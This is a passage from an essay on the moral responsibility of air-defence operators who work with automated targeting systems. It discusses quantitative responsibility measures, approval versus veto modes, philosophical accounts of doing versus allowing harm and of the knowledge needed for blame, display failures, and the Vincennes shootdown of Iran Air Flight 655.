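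The ideal and measured shares have a correlation of 0.98, but this is calculated from six averages, and the two shares still differ by 34 percentage points in the second row. The weak participants there overestimated themselves and overruled the strong system too often, which raised their share but made their decisions worse. Their combined sensitivity was 2.0, while the system's own was 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangle and obeying the light.

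Participants' ratings of their own contribution followed the same pattern as the measured shares, and Douer and Meyer conclude that these ratings were quite accurate. That seems a little generous, since a rating of 2.5 out of 7 can't be compared directly with 46%. Their statistical analysis also suggests that participants based the ratings more on how good the system seemed than on what they had contributed. If operators do the same, an operator's statement that "I just went along with the machine" may be better evidence of what they thought of the machine than of how they used it.

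Douer and Meyer (2020), in *Judging One’s Own or Another Person’s Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, put another 60 students in pairs. One student did the inspection task, as a weak detector with each system in turn, while the other sat behind and watched. Both rated the system, the active student's ability and that student's contribution. Their ratings were broadly similar, but the active students tended to blame bad outcomes on the system more than on their own limits, while the observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when judging the active student's share. Douer and Meyer also report that managers in a factory control room held operators more responsible for bad outcomes than the model justified. (That application, described in *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019), covered only simple automation and one type of failure.)

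In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame for a crash on the driver, even though they recognised that automation had reduced the driver's ability to avoid it. Outsiders may judge weapon operators the same way, and computing the operator's share in the outcome might help correct that judgment.

More recent studies tend to collect ratings of responsibility without computing shares. In the first study in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026), participants imagined assessing loan applications with either an AI system or a human colleague, then rated their own responsibility for a bad outcome from 0 to 100. The hypothesis was that people hold themselves more responsible when their partner is an AI. These ratings can't confirm or refute a ResQu share, because the participants made no decisions from which to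 calculate one.

The operator's share would be hard to calculate for a real weapon crew. The method requires many decisions and stable behaviour, but crews learn and get tired. Patriot's few missile engagements early in the 2003 war would not be enough to estimate how often its crews overruled it. Drills could supply more decisions, but operators may follow the machine more readily, or less readily, when nobody's life is at stake.

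### Arbitrary and informed departures

Suppose the system in the worked example is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. One operator departs from its recommendation at random 5% of the time. Another has an independent source of information and departs exactly when the recommendation is wrong.

| Operator | Share | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Follows every recommendation | 0% | 50 |
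| Departs at random 5% of the time | 29% | 95 |
| Departs only when the recommendation is wrong | 29% | 0 |

So arbitrary departures from the system's recommendations raise the operator's share as much as informed ones. This is defensible for a measure of causal influence, because both departing operators changed the outcome of 50 engagements in 1,000. It also matters less for the ideal share, since a rational operator departs only for a reason. But blame requires that the operator was responding to reasons, and a measured share can't show whether that was so. To find out, an investigator has to look at which recommendations the operator overruled.

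A low share doesn't show that the operator was useless either. If the system is wrong 1% of the time and the operator catches every error, the operator's share is 8%. Douer and Meyer propose the share as a measure of how meaningful human involvement is, but it would be strange to call an operator's involvement nearly meaningless when they prevent every wrongful shot.

### Average contribution and blame for one decision

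Suppose an operator with a share of 8% gets a false alert in the 40-second case, sends the IFF query, sees a friendly reply with 12 seconds to spare, and consents anyway. This operator had a clear chance to prevent the death, and rarely changing the outcome of other engagements is no excuse. An operator with a share of 60% may have had no way to spot the same error. The share is an average over all the situations the operator might meet, but blame for a shot depends on what the operator could see and do that time. Douer and Meyer say that their averages don't measure responsibility for a single past event.

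A low measured share may be the operator's own fault. An operator whose refuse button is disconnected has a measured share of zero, and so does one whose button works but who approves everything without looking. If a low share were an excuse, the second operator could escape blame by being careless.

An ideal share of exactly zero means that a rational operator with the information the role provides would never depart from the machine's recommendation, whatever that information showed. Douer and Meyer mention an operator in an isolated room who presses a button to authorise a weapon whenever a light goes on. The light is this operator's only information, so they have no reason to refuse one authorisation rather than another, and it seems unfair to blame them for failing to pick out the wrong one. An operator whose ideal share is 8% doesn't have the same excuse, because the case in question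 might be one of the rare occasions when a rational operator would refuse.

The share also shouldn't be treated as a portion of blame, so that an operator with a share of 8% gets 8% of the blame and the designers get the rest. Douer and Meyer compare their model to the way courts sometimes divide damages in proportion to each party's contribution. Blame, unlike damages, isn't a fixed sum to be divided. If an operator ignores a friendly reply, that conduct is no better because a designer knowingly left a fault in the labelling software.

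People do seem to trade off blame in this way. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham ran three studies in which 628 participants judged stories about humans and machines in driving, medicine and the military. In the third study, blame for one party reduced blame for the other. In all three, though, participants based blame on who had violated a norm, whether human or machine. According to *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, people's judgments of responsibility may also reflect a person's authority, duties and opportunities to prevent the error. A ResQu share does not show whether the operator violated a norm or neglected a duty.

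### A measure for a single event

*Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) offers two other measures for judging a single past decision. The first estimates how much of the information behind the decision came from the person's own observation, and the second estimates how reasonable the action was, given what the person knew at the time.

In one example, 20% of objects are signals (things worth detecting), and the system classifies an object as a signal. The probability that it is one is 72% based on the system's classification alone and 1% based on the person's observation alone. Combining the two properly gives 8%, much closer to the person's estimate, and by the first measure the person contributed 79% of the information. The person rejects the object, which turns out to be a signal. Under the example's payoffs, the expected value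 was 7.6 for rejecting and −8.4 for accepting, so the rejection was fully reasonable by the second measure despite the bad outcome.

This is much closer to what an investigator needs. The reasonableness score reliably identifies the best action, but how unreasonable it makes the other actions look depends on the arbitrary choice of units for the payoffs. Douer and Meyer calculate the score by raising the mathematical constant *e* to the expected value of the chosen action and dividing by the same quantity for the best action. Accepting the object scores almost zero, because *e* to the power of −16 is tiny. Dividing all the payoffs by 100 would change only their units, but the power would become −0.16 and accepting would count as 85% reasonable.

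A bigger problem for weapon crews is that the score depends on the information the operator had, even if they did little to get it. Suppose the operator in the 40-second case skips the IFF query and consents because the label is hostile. If hostile labels are usually right, consenting scores as fully reasonable. An operator who sent the query, saw a friendly reply and consented anyway could score close to zero. Both deserve criticism, but the score would count against only the second. An investigator could avoid this by adding "send the query first" to the list of possible actions. That would require a model of how long each action takes, which Douer and Meyer leave to future work.

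## Approving an engagement and failing to stop one

If the operator in the 40-second case does nothing, the friendly pilot lives in approval mode and dies in veto mode. Now suppose the operator acts, but hesitates over the alert and starts the IFF query at 25 seconds. The friendly reply arrives at 35 seconds and deciding takes another eight, so the refusal comes three seconds too late. The delay does no harm in approval mode, because the weapon doesn't fire without consent, but in veto mode it kills the pilot.

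Doing nothing isn't safe in approval mode either, because the label might be right.

| Operator does nothing | Object is a friendly aircraft | Object is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| Approval mode | No shot; the pilot lands | No shot; the missile gets through |
| Veto mode | Weapon fires; the pilot dies | Weapon fires and probably stops the missile |

An operator who kills the pilot in approval mode has pressed a button to do it, whereas in veto mode the operator may not have moved. Many people feel that this makes a moral difference.

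### Approval and veto on the scales of automation

The best-known scale of automation goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). In its familiar ten-level form, the person does everything at level 1 and the computer does everything at level 10. Approval and veto are one step apart near the middle. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it allows the person a restricted time to veto before it acts.

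Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, adapted this kind of scale to weapons and cut it to five levels:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. The program lists targets and a person chooses among them.
3. The program selects a target and a person must approve the attack.
4. The program selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto the attack.
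5. The program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey thinks levels 3, 4 and 5 are unacceptable. He rejects approval because people tend to accept what a computer proposes, and he expects a short veto window to make this worse. He also objects that veto mode undermines legal presumptions that protect civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless someone intervenes. Under the law of war, soldiers must treat a person as a civilian if they are in doubt, but in veto mode the weapon fires if the operator is still in doubt and hasn't intervened. That is a good reason to dislike veto mode, but it doesn't settle how much to blame an operator who has to work in it.

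### The doctrine of doing and allowing

The doctrine of doing and allowing holds that doing harm is harder to justify than merely allowing it. The philosopher Fiona Woollard illustrates it in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* with a mountain rescuer who is driving two badly injured men to hospital and sees a third man trapped in the path of a rolling boulder. It seems permissible to drive on and save the two, although the third man will die. But if the boulder were blocking the road, it would seem wrong to push it onto the third man to get through, although the outcome would be the same.

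Philippa Foot, whose 1967 article began the modern debate, distinguished doing harm from allowing it by how a person relates to the sequence of events that leads to the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* sets out her four relations. A person does harm by initiating the sequence, or by sustaining it when it would otherwise have stopped. A person allows harm by enabling the sequence, which means removing a barrier that would have halted it, or by forbearing to prevent it.

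Warren Quinn looked instead at the person's most direct contribution to the harm. The person does harm if that contribution is an action and allows it if the contribution is an inaction. Quinn defended the doctrine by arguing that if others could kill a man whenever they stood to gain more than he lost, his body would in effect belong to the community. He concluded that a person's right not to be harmed must be stronger than other people's right to be helped. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that one could just as well give priority to rights over the upper half of the body.

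Woollard tries to fill this gap. She argues that a person's body is their own only if others must not impose harm on it and the person is free not to put it constantly at others' service. She also develops Foot's account. A person does harm when their behaviour is part of the harmful sequence, and allows harm when their behaviour is only a condition for the sequence, as when they fail to rescue someone.

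### Whether a missed veto is an allowing

Consenting to a shot looks like enabling harm on Foot's list, though it ought to be a plain case of doing harm. The machine has already found the aircraft and calculated how to hit it, and consent removes the last barrier. But if consent only allows the harm, then nobody who approves an engagement ever kills anyone, which can't be right. Jonathan Schaffer has pointed out that the trigger of many guns also works by removing a barrier.

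Jeff McMahan's account gives a better answer. He says that removing a barrier merely allows harm only if the person who removes it also provided it, and the barrier either needs more effort from them or isn't yet working. The operator didn't provide the block that holds a weapon until someone consents, and the block stays in place by itself, so lifting it counts as doing harm.

Missing a veto, by contrast, counts as allowing harm on most accounts. Foot would call it forbearing to prevent, if the operator didn't start the sequence. Jonathan Bennett classes conduct as allowing when most of the ways the person could have behaved would have led to the same result, and nearly everything the operator could have done in those 40 seconds would have left the abort button unpressed. On Woollard's account, the operator is connected to the death only through a negative fact, that they did not press the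 button.

Woollard makes an exception when the missing barrier belonged to the victim. This exception doesn't seem to cover a friendly pilot in an agreed flight corridor, since the pilot hardly owns the operator's attention, though one could argue that the pilot is owed the operator's veto and that withholding it therefore does harm. Woollard's account may need further revision anyway, because *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*, a review of her book, argues that the account misses some clear cases of doing harm.

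Quinn's view is the most useful here because it divides missed vetoes into two kinds. He imagines a train passenger who sees someone tied to the track ahead. The passenger could stop the train but doesn't, because they want to get where it is going. Quinn says this passenger kills, since the train is serving the passenger's purpose. If the passenger had some other reason for not stopping the train, and wouldn't have minded someone else stopping it, the passenger would only have let the person die.

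Like the first passenger, an operator who read "hostile", agreed and let the weapon fire would have objected if a colleague had aborted the shot. An operator who froze, or who was still waiting for the IFF reply, would have been relieved. So an investigator can ask how the operator would have reacted if someone else had aborted the shot, and may find evidence in what the operator said at the time.

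### What the doctrine implies about blame

Even if missing a veto counts as allowing harm rather than doing it, it may be just as blameworthy as consent. James Rachels compared Smith, who drowns his young cousin in the bath, with Jones, who comes to do the same, finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thought Jones was no better than Smith. The same seems true of two operators who recognise an aircraft as friendly and want its pilot dead, if one consents to the shot and the other lets the veto window run out.

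Shelly Kagan objects to drawing a general conclusion from a pair like this, because a factor can matter in some cases and not in others. Quinn's simpler answer is that the doctrine is about how much it takes to justify an act, and two unjustified acts can be equally bad. It takes less to justify the police entering a home without permission than a neighbour doing so, but an unjustified police break-in is, if anything, worse. Quinn says blame depends much more on motive and expected harm.

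This limits how much the doctrine can help operators who shoot down friendly aircraft, because they need an excuse, not a justification. If two operators had the same information and skipped the same check, their motives and the harm they should have expected may be identical. The fact that one pressed a button and the other didn't is a weak reason to blame them differently.

Investigators should also be careful about the words "fired" and "failed to stop". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cushman and colleagues (2008) found that people's moral judgments affect whether they classify behaviour as doing or allowing. Someone who already thinks an operator behaved badly may be quicker to say that the operator killed the pilot, and may then treat that description as a further reason for blame.

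### Switching the system on and taking over a watch

Foot says that an allowed sequence is one that "did not start by our agency", which raises a problem when the operator switched the system on. Suppose an operator starts the system in veto mode at the beginning of a watch and fails to veto an engagement two hours later. The operator then seems to have let their own earlier act become a killing.

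In a similar case from philosophy, an agent puts poison in a teapot in the morning, and someone will drink from it in the afternoon unless the agent warns them. Jason Hanna thinks the agent must give the warning even if the agent could save five strangers from drowning instead. That makes failing to warn worse than an ordinary failure to help. But the agent may not drive over an innocent person to deliver the warning, even if five people are about to drink the tea, so failing to warn isn't as bad as killing.

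The operator who switched the system on may be in a similar middle position, but the poisoner is a harsh comparison. Unlike poisoning tea, switching on an air-defence system is usually proper, and often somebody else ordered it. The operator is more like a person who lights a fire in a grate and then has to watch it.

An operator who inherits a running system did not start it, but has agreed to watch it. This matters because many other people, such as the ship's cook, also failed to stop the shot. The operator differs from them in having both the means to intervene and the duty to do so. A parent who doesn't feed a child also merely allows harm, but that isn't much of a defence. Foot even says that an actor who doesn't turn up spoils the performance rather than allowing it to be spoiled, and veto mode depends on its operator in much the same way.

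But the duty can't require the impossible. An operator who takes over with 15 seconds left on an alert doesn't have time to stop the shot, because reading the alert, deciding and acting takes 18 seconds. If the handover was reasonable, it seems unfair to blame the new operator for the shot.

### The child who would have drowned anyway

Fischer (1997), in *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, considers when people are responsible for what they fail to do. In his main example, John sees a child struggling in the sea and thinks he could easily save the child, but he can't be bothered and walks on. He doesn't know that the child is about to drown and would die even if he tried to help. In a variant, John has enough time to reach the child, but sharks would eat him on the way. Fischer says that in both cases John may be to blame for deciding not to try and for not trying, but not for failing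 to save the child.

Fischer and Ravizza had used these cases in 1991 to argue that people can be responsible for an act they couldn't avoid, but responsible for failing to do something only if they could have done it. They compared John with Matthew, who dives in and rescues a child without hesitating. If Matthew had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have driven him into the water anyway. He deserves praise for the rescue even though he couldn't have avoided it.

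This asymmetry would have made the choice of mode very important. An operator could be to blame for consenting to a shot even if they couldn't have refused it, but would never be to blame for failing to veto a shot they couldn't have vetoed.

Frankfurt replied in 1994 that whether someone is responsible for failing to act depends on why they couldn't have acted. Suppose the sea is safe, but an irresistible desire to do something else would have overwhelmed John if he had started to consider a rescue. He never considers it, so the desire never arises. He seems responsible for not saving the child, although he couldn't have saved it. Alison McIntyre made the same point with a forest ranger who has a duty to stop a fire by lighting a backfire and decides not to. The ranger isn't responsible for failing to stop the fire if the matches were wet, but is responsible if they were dry and a neurologist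 stood by to block any thought of using them.

Fischer accepted these verdicts and gave up the asymmetry. Neither acts nor omissions, he now says, require the ability to do otherwise. Both require guidance control, which for an omission with consequences has two parts:

- The failure to move must meet the same conditions that an act would have to meet.
- The outcome must be sensitive to the person's movements. If they had moved differently and events had run their normal course, the outcome would have been different.

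In the original case, John fails the second part because the child drowns whatever he does. He passes both parts when the only obstacle was a desire that never arose.

McIntyre thinks this makes people responsible for too much. She imagines a guest who politely declines a dish of fried crickets. To decide to eat them, the guest would have had to look more closely, which would have caused overwhelming revulsion. It seems odd to hold the guest responsible for not eating them. Fischer replies that the revulsion played no part in what the guest did. He would presumably also say that if an operator ignores an alert out of boredom, the panic they would have felt on reading it doesn't excuse them.

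### An abort that would have come too late

Suppose an operator in veto mode sees the alert, thinks it might be a mistake and can't be bothered to check. Unknown to the operator, a fault delays the stop command by a minute, so it would have come too late to save the pilot. This is the same position as John's. The operator deserves quite severe blame for not trying, since they believed a life might depend on it, but they aren't to blame for failing to save the pilot. An investigation therefore needs to establish whether a stop command would have worked in time, as well as whether the operator gave one.

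Blame for not trying depends on what the operator believed. If they knew that the stop command was useless, there was nothing to try.

The reason an abort was late also matters. Two operators might each press the button three seconds after the last moment to abort. The first operator's alert appeared with only 15 seconds left, and they responded in the minimum 18 seconds. The second had the full 40 seconds but spent 25 of them finishing a conversation, which left the same 15 seconds. Starting earlier would have saved the pilot. Fischer's test should therefore cover the whole window, and by that measure the second operator had control of the outcome.

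A backup weapon makes the test harder to apply. Suppose the abort would have worked, but a neighbouring battery with the same false label would then have fired. Fischer sets aside events that never occurred and would have started a new chain of causes leading to the same result. The neighbour's shot doesn't count under that rule, so the operator can still be to blame for the death. This seems right, since a killer isn't excused just because another killer was waiting. But the sharks never attacked John either, and Fischer still counts them in John's favour. He admits that it isn't always clear which events would start a new chain, and backup weapons are close to the borderline.

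### What a new default changes

There is pressure to replace approval with veto. An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief argues that when an adversary operates at machine speed, human review can be both a safeguard and "a structural disadvantage". The 40-second case suggests that the change would not be kinder to operators, even though they would no longer have to approve a killing.

| Operator facing the friendly aircraft | Approval mode | Veto mode |
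|---|---|---|
| Sends the IFF query in time and acts on the reply | Pilot lives | Pilot lives |
| Goes by the label without checking | Pilot dies | Pilot dies |
| Is still unsure after 40 seconds | Pilot lives | Pilot dies |

Careless operators skip the same check whether the weapon waits for approval or fires unless stopped, and they deserve about the same blame in both modes. Firing by default changes the outcome only for operators who are slow or in doubt, because a delay that would be harmless if the weapon needed approval results in a death.

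Veto mode gives some operators a better excuse. Bennett thinks there is no moral difference between doing and allowing as such, but that it is worse to cause a harm one could easily have avoided. An operator in approval mode can spare the pilot by doing almost anything other than pressing "consent", whereas one in veto mode must take one particular action in time. That isn't much to ask with 40 seconds, but it may be with 20, and an operator who then misses the veto deserves less blame than one who consents to the same shot without checking.

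Designers may also influence how people see the case. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600 people. 72% preferred the plan with a certain result when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but only 22% did when the same outcomes were described as deaths. Some philosophers suspect that the intuitions behind the doctrine of doing and allowing also depend on the baseline a description suggests. Frances Kamm replies that, apart from cases with more than one sufficient cause, the right baseline is what would happen if the person didn't intervene. But the designer of a weapon decides what it does if its crew doesn't intervene.

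Choosing between approval mode and veto mode is an action, and whoever chooses has months to think about it. If the operator freezes, the weapon fires in veto mode and doesn't fire in approval mode. The earlier calculation of expected deaths can help with the choice. It assumed a missile that would kill 20 people, an aircraft with a crew of two, and an interceptor that stops 80% of missiles. If half of all alerts are real missiles, each freeze leads to an average of 10 deaths in approval mode and 3 in veto mode. If only 5% are real, the averages are 1 death in approval mode and 2.1 in veto mode. So veto mode may be the right choice during a missile barrage and the wrong one when many friendly aircraft are flying nearby. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose if-then rules along these lines, in which the mission, the place and the way the weapon works determine how much human control each use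 requires.

People who choose veto mode where false alerts are common, knowing that some operators will freeze, share responsibility for the deaths that follow. It is less clear whether those people do harm or allow it. In *The New Trolley Problem*, Woollard argues that the differences between human drivers and driverless cars affect how the distinction between doing and allowing harm applies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks that for the designers and users of machines, the answer depends partly on norms and conventions that don't exist yet. Either way, blaming the people who chose veto mode doesn't by itself reduce the operator's blame, because there is no fixed amount of blame to divide between them.

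## What the display lets an operator know

The operator who consents to the shot in the 40-second case knows that she is firing, but not that there is a friendly pilot in the aircraft. Whether she meets the knowledge condition depends on which of these facts it requires her to know.

### Four things to be aware of

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a case in which John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill that Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks an arm. John seems blameworthy only if he is aware of what he is doing, its likely consequences, its moral significance, and his alternatives. The operator knows something about each of these, but she lacks the facts that would have stopped her.

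| Object of awareness | What the operator knows | What she doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Her action | She is firing at a track labelled hostile | She is firing at a friendly aircraft |
| Its consequences | The interceptor will probably destroy the object | A colleague will die |
| Its moral significance | Killing a colleague for no good reason is wrong | This shot will do that |
| Her alternatives | She can refuse consent | An IFF query would reveal the mistake |

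To be blameworthy, John must be aware of his action under the description for which he would be blamed. If he thinks the button is a light switch, he knows that he is pressing a button, but nobody would blame him for that. Similarly, nobody would blame the operator simply for firing at a hostile track.

Philosophers disagree about how specific a person's belief about the consequences must be for them to be blameworthy. Some think John must have believed that Mary might break her arm, others only that someone might get hurt. The operator doesn't meet even the looser requirement, because she thinks the object is a missile with nobody inside. The captain of the Vincennes does meet it, because he thought he was firing at a crewed fighter. But that can't be enough to make him blameworthy, since he also thought he was defending his ship. So we can infer little about a weapon crew's blame from the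 fact that they expected to kill somebody, unless we also know whom they thought they were killing and why.

Philosophers also disagree about what awareness of an act's moral significance blame requires. Some require a belief that the act is wrong, while others require only awareness of the features that make it wrong, such as the presence of a colleague. The operator has neither, so the dispute does not affect her case. It would matter for someone who recognised an airliner and fired anyway, thinking that enemy civilians were fair targets.

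Neil Levy holds that people are to blame only if they believed they had alternatives and understood their significance. The operator knows that she can refuse. But if her screen has no countdown, she may wrongly think that she has no time for a query, and on Levy's view that belief counts in her favour. Carolina Sartorio thinks people can be to blame even if they believe they have no alternative, but only if that belief doesn't interfere with their deliberation. The operator's belief that she has no time for a query does interfere with hers.

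Blame requires slightly less than knowledge. Gideon Rosen describes a man who poisons his wife with arsenic bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. The man's evidence was too poor for him to know that it was arsenic, but he correctly believed that it was, and he is no less guilty for lacking knowledge.

Certainty isn't necessary for blame either. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alexander Guerrero thinks people are blameworthy for eating meat if they know they don't know whether the animal had significant moral status. They can safely eat something else, whereas an operator in doubt has no safe option. Her doubt is a reason to send a query, but it doesn't settle what she should do if there is no time for one.

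### Whether the awareness has to be conscious

Suppose the operator learned in training that two radars working close together can produce false tracks. Two radars are working close together tonight, but she does not think of this risk during the 40 seconds. If somebody had asked her about it, she would have remembered it at once.

Michael Zimmerman would say that she wasn't aware of it in the way blame requires. He thinks the belief has to be occurrent, meaning consciously in mind, because nobody can deliberately act on a belief, or in spite of it, without thinking of it. Levy has offered a related argument that people can reasonably be expected to do only what they could do by explicit reasoning, which can't use a fact they aren't thinking about.

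Others hold that a dispositional belief is enough for blame, meaning one the person would bring to mind under the right conditions. Ishtiyaque Haji gives the example of Tara, who knows she shouldn't drink a third gin and tonic but drinks it without thinking about that. A babysitter who forgets a child's allergy also seems blameworthy. And if only conscious beliefs counted, people could avoid blame by taking care not to think about what they were doing.

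That last point seems decisive against requiring conscious awareness in general. But Levy's argument is stronger when there is less time to remember. A babysitter has all afternoon to remember the allergy, whereas the operator has a few seconds and needs something to jog her memory. It would be fairer to count the training against her if the screen marked the overlapping radars than if it didn't.

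A third group, the capacitarians, think blame does not always require awareness. On their view, a person can be to blame for what they should and could have noticed, given their evidence, their abilities and their opportunity to take the evidence in. In George Sher's standard example, Alessandra leaves the family dog in a hot van while she collects her children from school. A row with the school keeps her for hours, she forgets the dog, and she finds it unconscious. Sher thinks she is to blame, even though she bore the dog no ill will.

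Levy and Matthew Talbert suspect that people reach this verdict because the outcome was bad and they wrongly infer that Alessandra didn't care. But Murray and colleagues found in 2019 that people's judgments of forgetful agents depended mainly on whether the agent had an adequate opportunity to remember. A harder objection is that noticing happens to people, so they may not control it well enough to deserve blame for failing to notice something.

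The capacitarian test still seems the most useful one for a weapon crew, because an investigator can find out what was on the screen, for how long, and whether a trained person could have taken it in. It is also demanding, since it can count against an operator who had no inkling that anything was wrong. Its demands are about noticing, though, and it is a separate matter whether someone should have gone looking. An operator who overlooks a friendly IFF reply on her screen has failed to notice something, and one who never sends the query has failed to inquire. (Failing to inquire can make ignorance a person's own fault, which needs a discussion of its own.)

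### Four ways a display can fail

Invisible display faults generally excuse an operator more than visible ones, because an operator who can see a gap in her information can do something about it.

The display may show false data. Ding's *Machine Failing*, a study of how software contributes to military accidents, describes "ghost tracks" from the 2003 war in Iraq. When Patriot radars operating close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could produce the track of a ballistic missile that didn't exist. A crew that sees such a track is reading its screen correctly. False data fully excuses a crew if every check it has time for would show the same false data. It doesn't fully excuse the operator in the 40-second case, because the operator had time to send the IFF query, which would have exposed the false label.

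A display may also not show how the system or crew arrived at a label. "Hostile" looks the same whether it rests on five good sensor readings or one bad one. This is the weakest of the four excuses, because the operator can see that the reasons are missing. If she has 40 seconds, not knowing why the track was labelled hostile is a reason to query it. With only 20 seconds, she can't query it, so the missing reasons are a much better excuse.

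Sometimes the whole system has degraded and the display doesn't show it. In the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's computer had run continuously for so long that a timing error had spoiled its tracking. Specialists already knew about the error and had written a patch, but they didn't treat it as urgent because they doubted that crews would run the computer so long without restarting it. A crew in that position has no particular reason to doubt the display and can't see that any information is missing. Unless someone has warned the crew, it has about as good an excuse as operators can have.

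Finally, a display may hold the right data in a form that nobody can read in time. How far this excuses an operator depends on how much time she has. Suppose she can tell whether a track is climbing only by reading its altitude twice, ten seconds apart. She has time for that in the 40-second case, but a 20-second window leaves her only two seconds to spare. Even then, she can report that she doesn't know, so the lack of time doesn't excuse her for reporting that the track is descending.

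### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz and, according to Ding, was inside Iranian waters. *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), the official American inquiry, reconstructed the next few minutes from the ship's data tapes and its crew's testimony.

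The crew had reasons to expect an air attack. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared. There had been intelligence warnings of trouble over the 4 July weekend. In April, Iranian fighters had taken off from the same airfield during a sea battle with the Americans. Flight 655 left Bandar Abbas for Dubai 27 minutes late, on a course towards the ship.

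| Time (GMT) | What the system recorded | What the crew did and reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | New track at 47 nautical miles, replying to IFF in Mode III | An operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:49 | About 4,000 feet at 40 miles | The ship starts radio warnings |
| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still only Mode III | An operator sees a Mode II reply and announces an F-14; another tags the track "F-14"; one of the ship's guns jams |
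| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | Captain Will Rogers tells his superior that he will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial flight, and Rogers raises a hand to acknowledge him |
| 06:52 | 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Rogers decides not to fire yet |
| 06:53 | 11,230 feet at 16 miles | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending and decides to fire |
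| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles at launch; 13,500 feet when hit | The ship later reports shooting down an F-14 at 7,800 feet, descending |

The tapes show the airliner climbing from take-off until the missiles hit it. Several of the ship's crew remembered it descending. Some also remembered an altitude of about 7,800 feet at or shortly before launch, but the tapes show the aircraft near that height only earlier in its climb and after the missiles hit. Memories of the wreck falling may have influenced the testimony, but they can't explain the reports of descent that Rogers heard before he fired.

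### How the crew saw altitude and identity

Rogers and his senior officers sat before four large screens that showed a track's position, course and speed, and any tag an operator attached to it. The screens could not show altitude in real time. Altitude appeared as a number on a small read-out at each console, for whichever track the user had selected. To tell whether an aircraft was climbing, the user had to remember one number and compare it with the next.

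Rogers had his own screen set to show the gunboats, which he thought were the more urgent threat, and he followed the aircraft by listening to reports. One operator kept reporting over a crowded voice circuit that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. Three others supported him, though not necessarily independently. Rogers's main adviser on air threats passed the reports on without looking at the read-out in front of him. A single glance would have shown him the aircraft's altitude but not whether it was climbing or descending. However, the altitude was above 12,000 feet, and the operator reporting the descent thought it had begun at about 11,000, so a glance should have raised a doubt.

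Nobody has settled why the operator got it wrong. A medical team attributed the error partly to stress. *The Vicennes incident* examines another possibility, that the crew confused two computer-assigned track numbers. The Vincennes first tracked the airliner as 4474 and then as 4131, while the number 4474 passed to a US Navy aircraft far away. By some accounts, nothing on the consoles alerted the crew to the change. Anyone who then called up 4474 would have seen accurate data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner.

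The tapes give some support to the idea that the change of track number misled someone. At 06:52 one operator selected track 4474 for five seconds. That track was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots. The ship later reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it had been about 385. But the operator who reported the descent later recalled that the airliner's number had changed while it was still more than 30 miles away, so he at least may have known about the change. If the swap misled somebody, that person has a far better excuse than someone who misread a correct number.

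The identification as an F-14 came from a separate box that displayed IFF replies. Iranian F-14s were known to reply in Mode II, and Airbus had never delivered an airliner that could. The operator had to set the box to a particular distance and adjust it by hand as the aircraft moved. He had set it to the airfield. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* concludes that the Mode II reply came from a military aircraft on the ground and that the operator attributed it to the one taking off. An officer had a sailor check the timetable of civilian flights, but the sailor did not find the flight because the room was dark, the flight was late and a time-zone difference caused confusion.

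After that, the large screen showed "F-14" beside the track but did not show that the label was based on a single reply. In fairness to the crew, the correct Mode III reply would not have proved that the aircraft was civilian, because Iranian military aircraft also used Mode III.

Two other pieces of evidence were weaker than they looked. Rogers was suspicious because the aircraft was off the centre of its air corridor. The corridor was 20 miles wide and the airliner was less than four miles from the middle, but the large screen showed the corridor as a single line, drawn slightly out of place. He also counted the aircraft's failure to answer warnings against it. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes Case Study*, only one warning was clear enough that the airliner's pilot could not have thought it was meant for someone else. Another ship, USS Sides, sent that warning 40 seconds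 before the launch.

The captain of the Sides saw much the same data and judged that the aircraft was no threat to his ship. That shows the data could support the right conclusion, though he was 18 miles away and nobody was shooting at him.

### The verdict on the captain

Fogarty concluded that Rogers had acted prudently, given the information he used, the time he had and his belief that his ship was in danger. The report found no negligent or culpable conduct by anyone in the US Navy. It also concedes that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the computer system's information.

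General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, agreed about Rogers but censured the air-threat adviser for not making sure his information was accurate. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended cancelling the censure, and the Secretary of Defense cancelled it.

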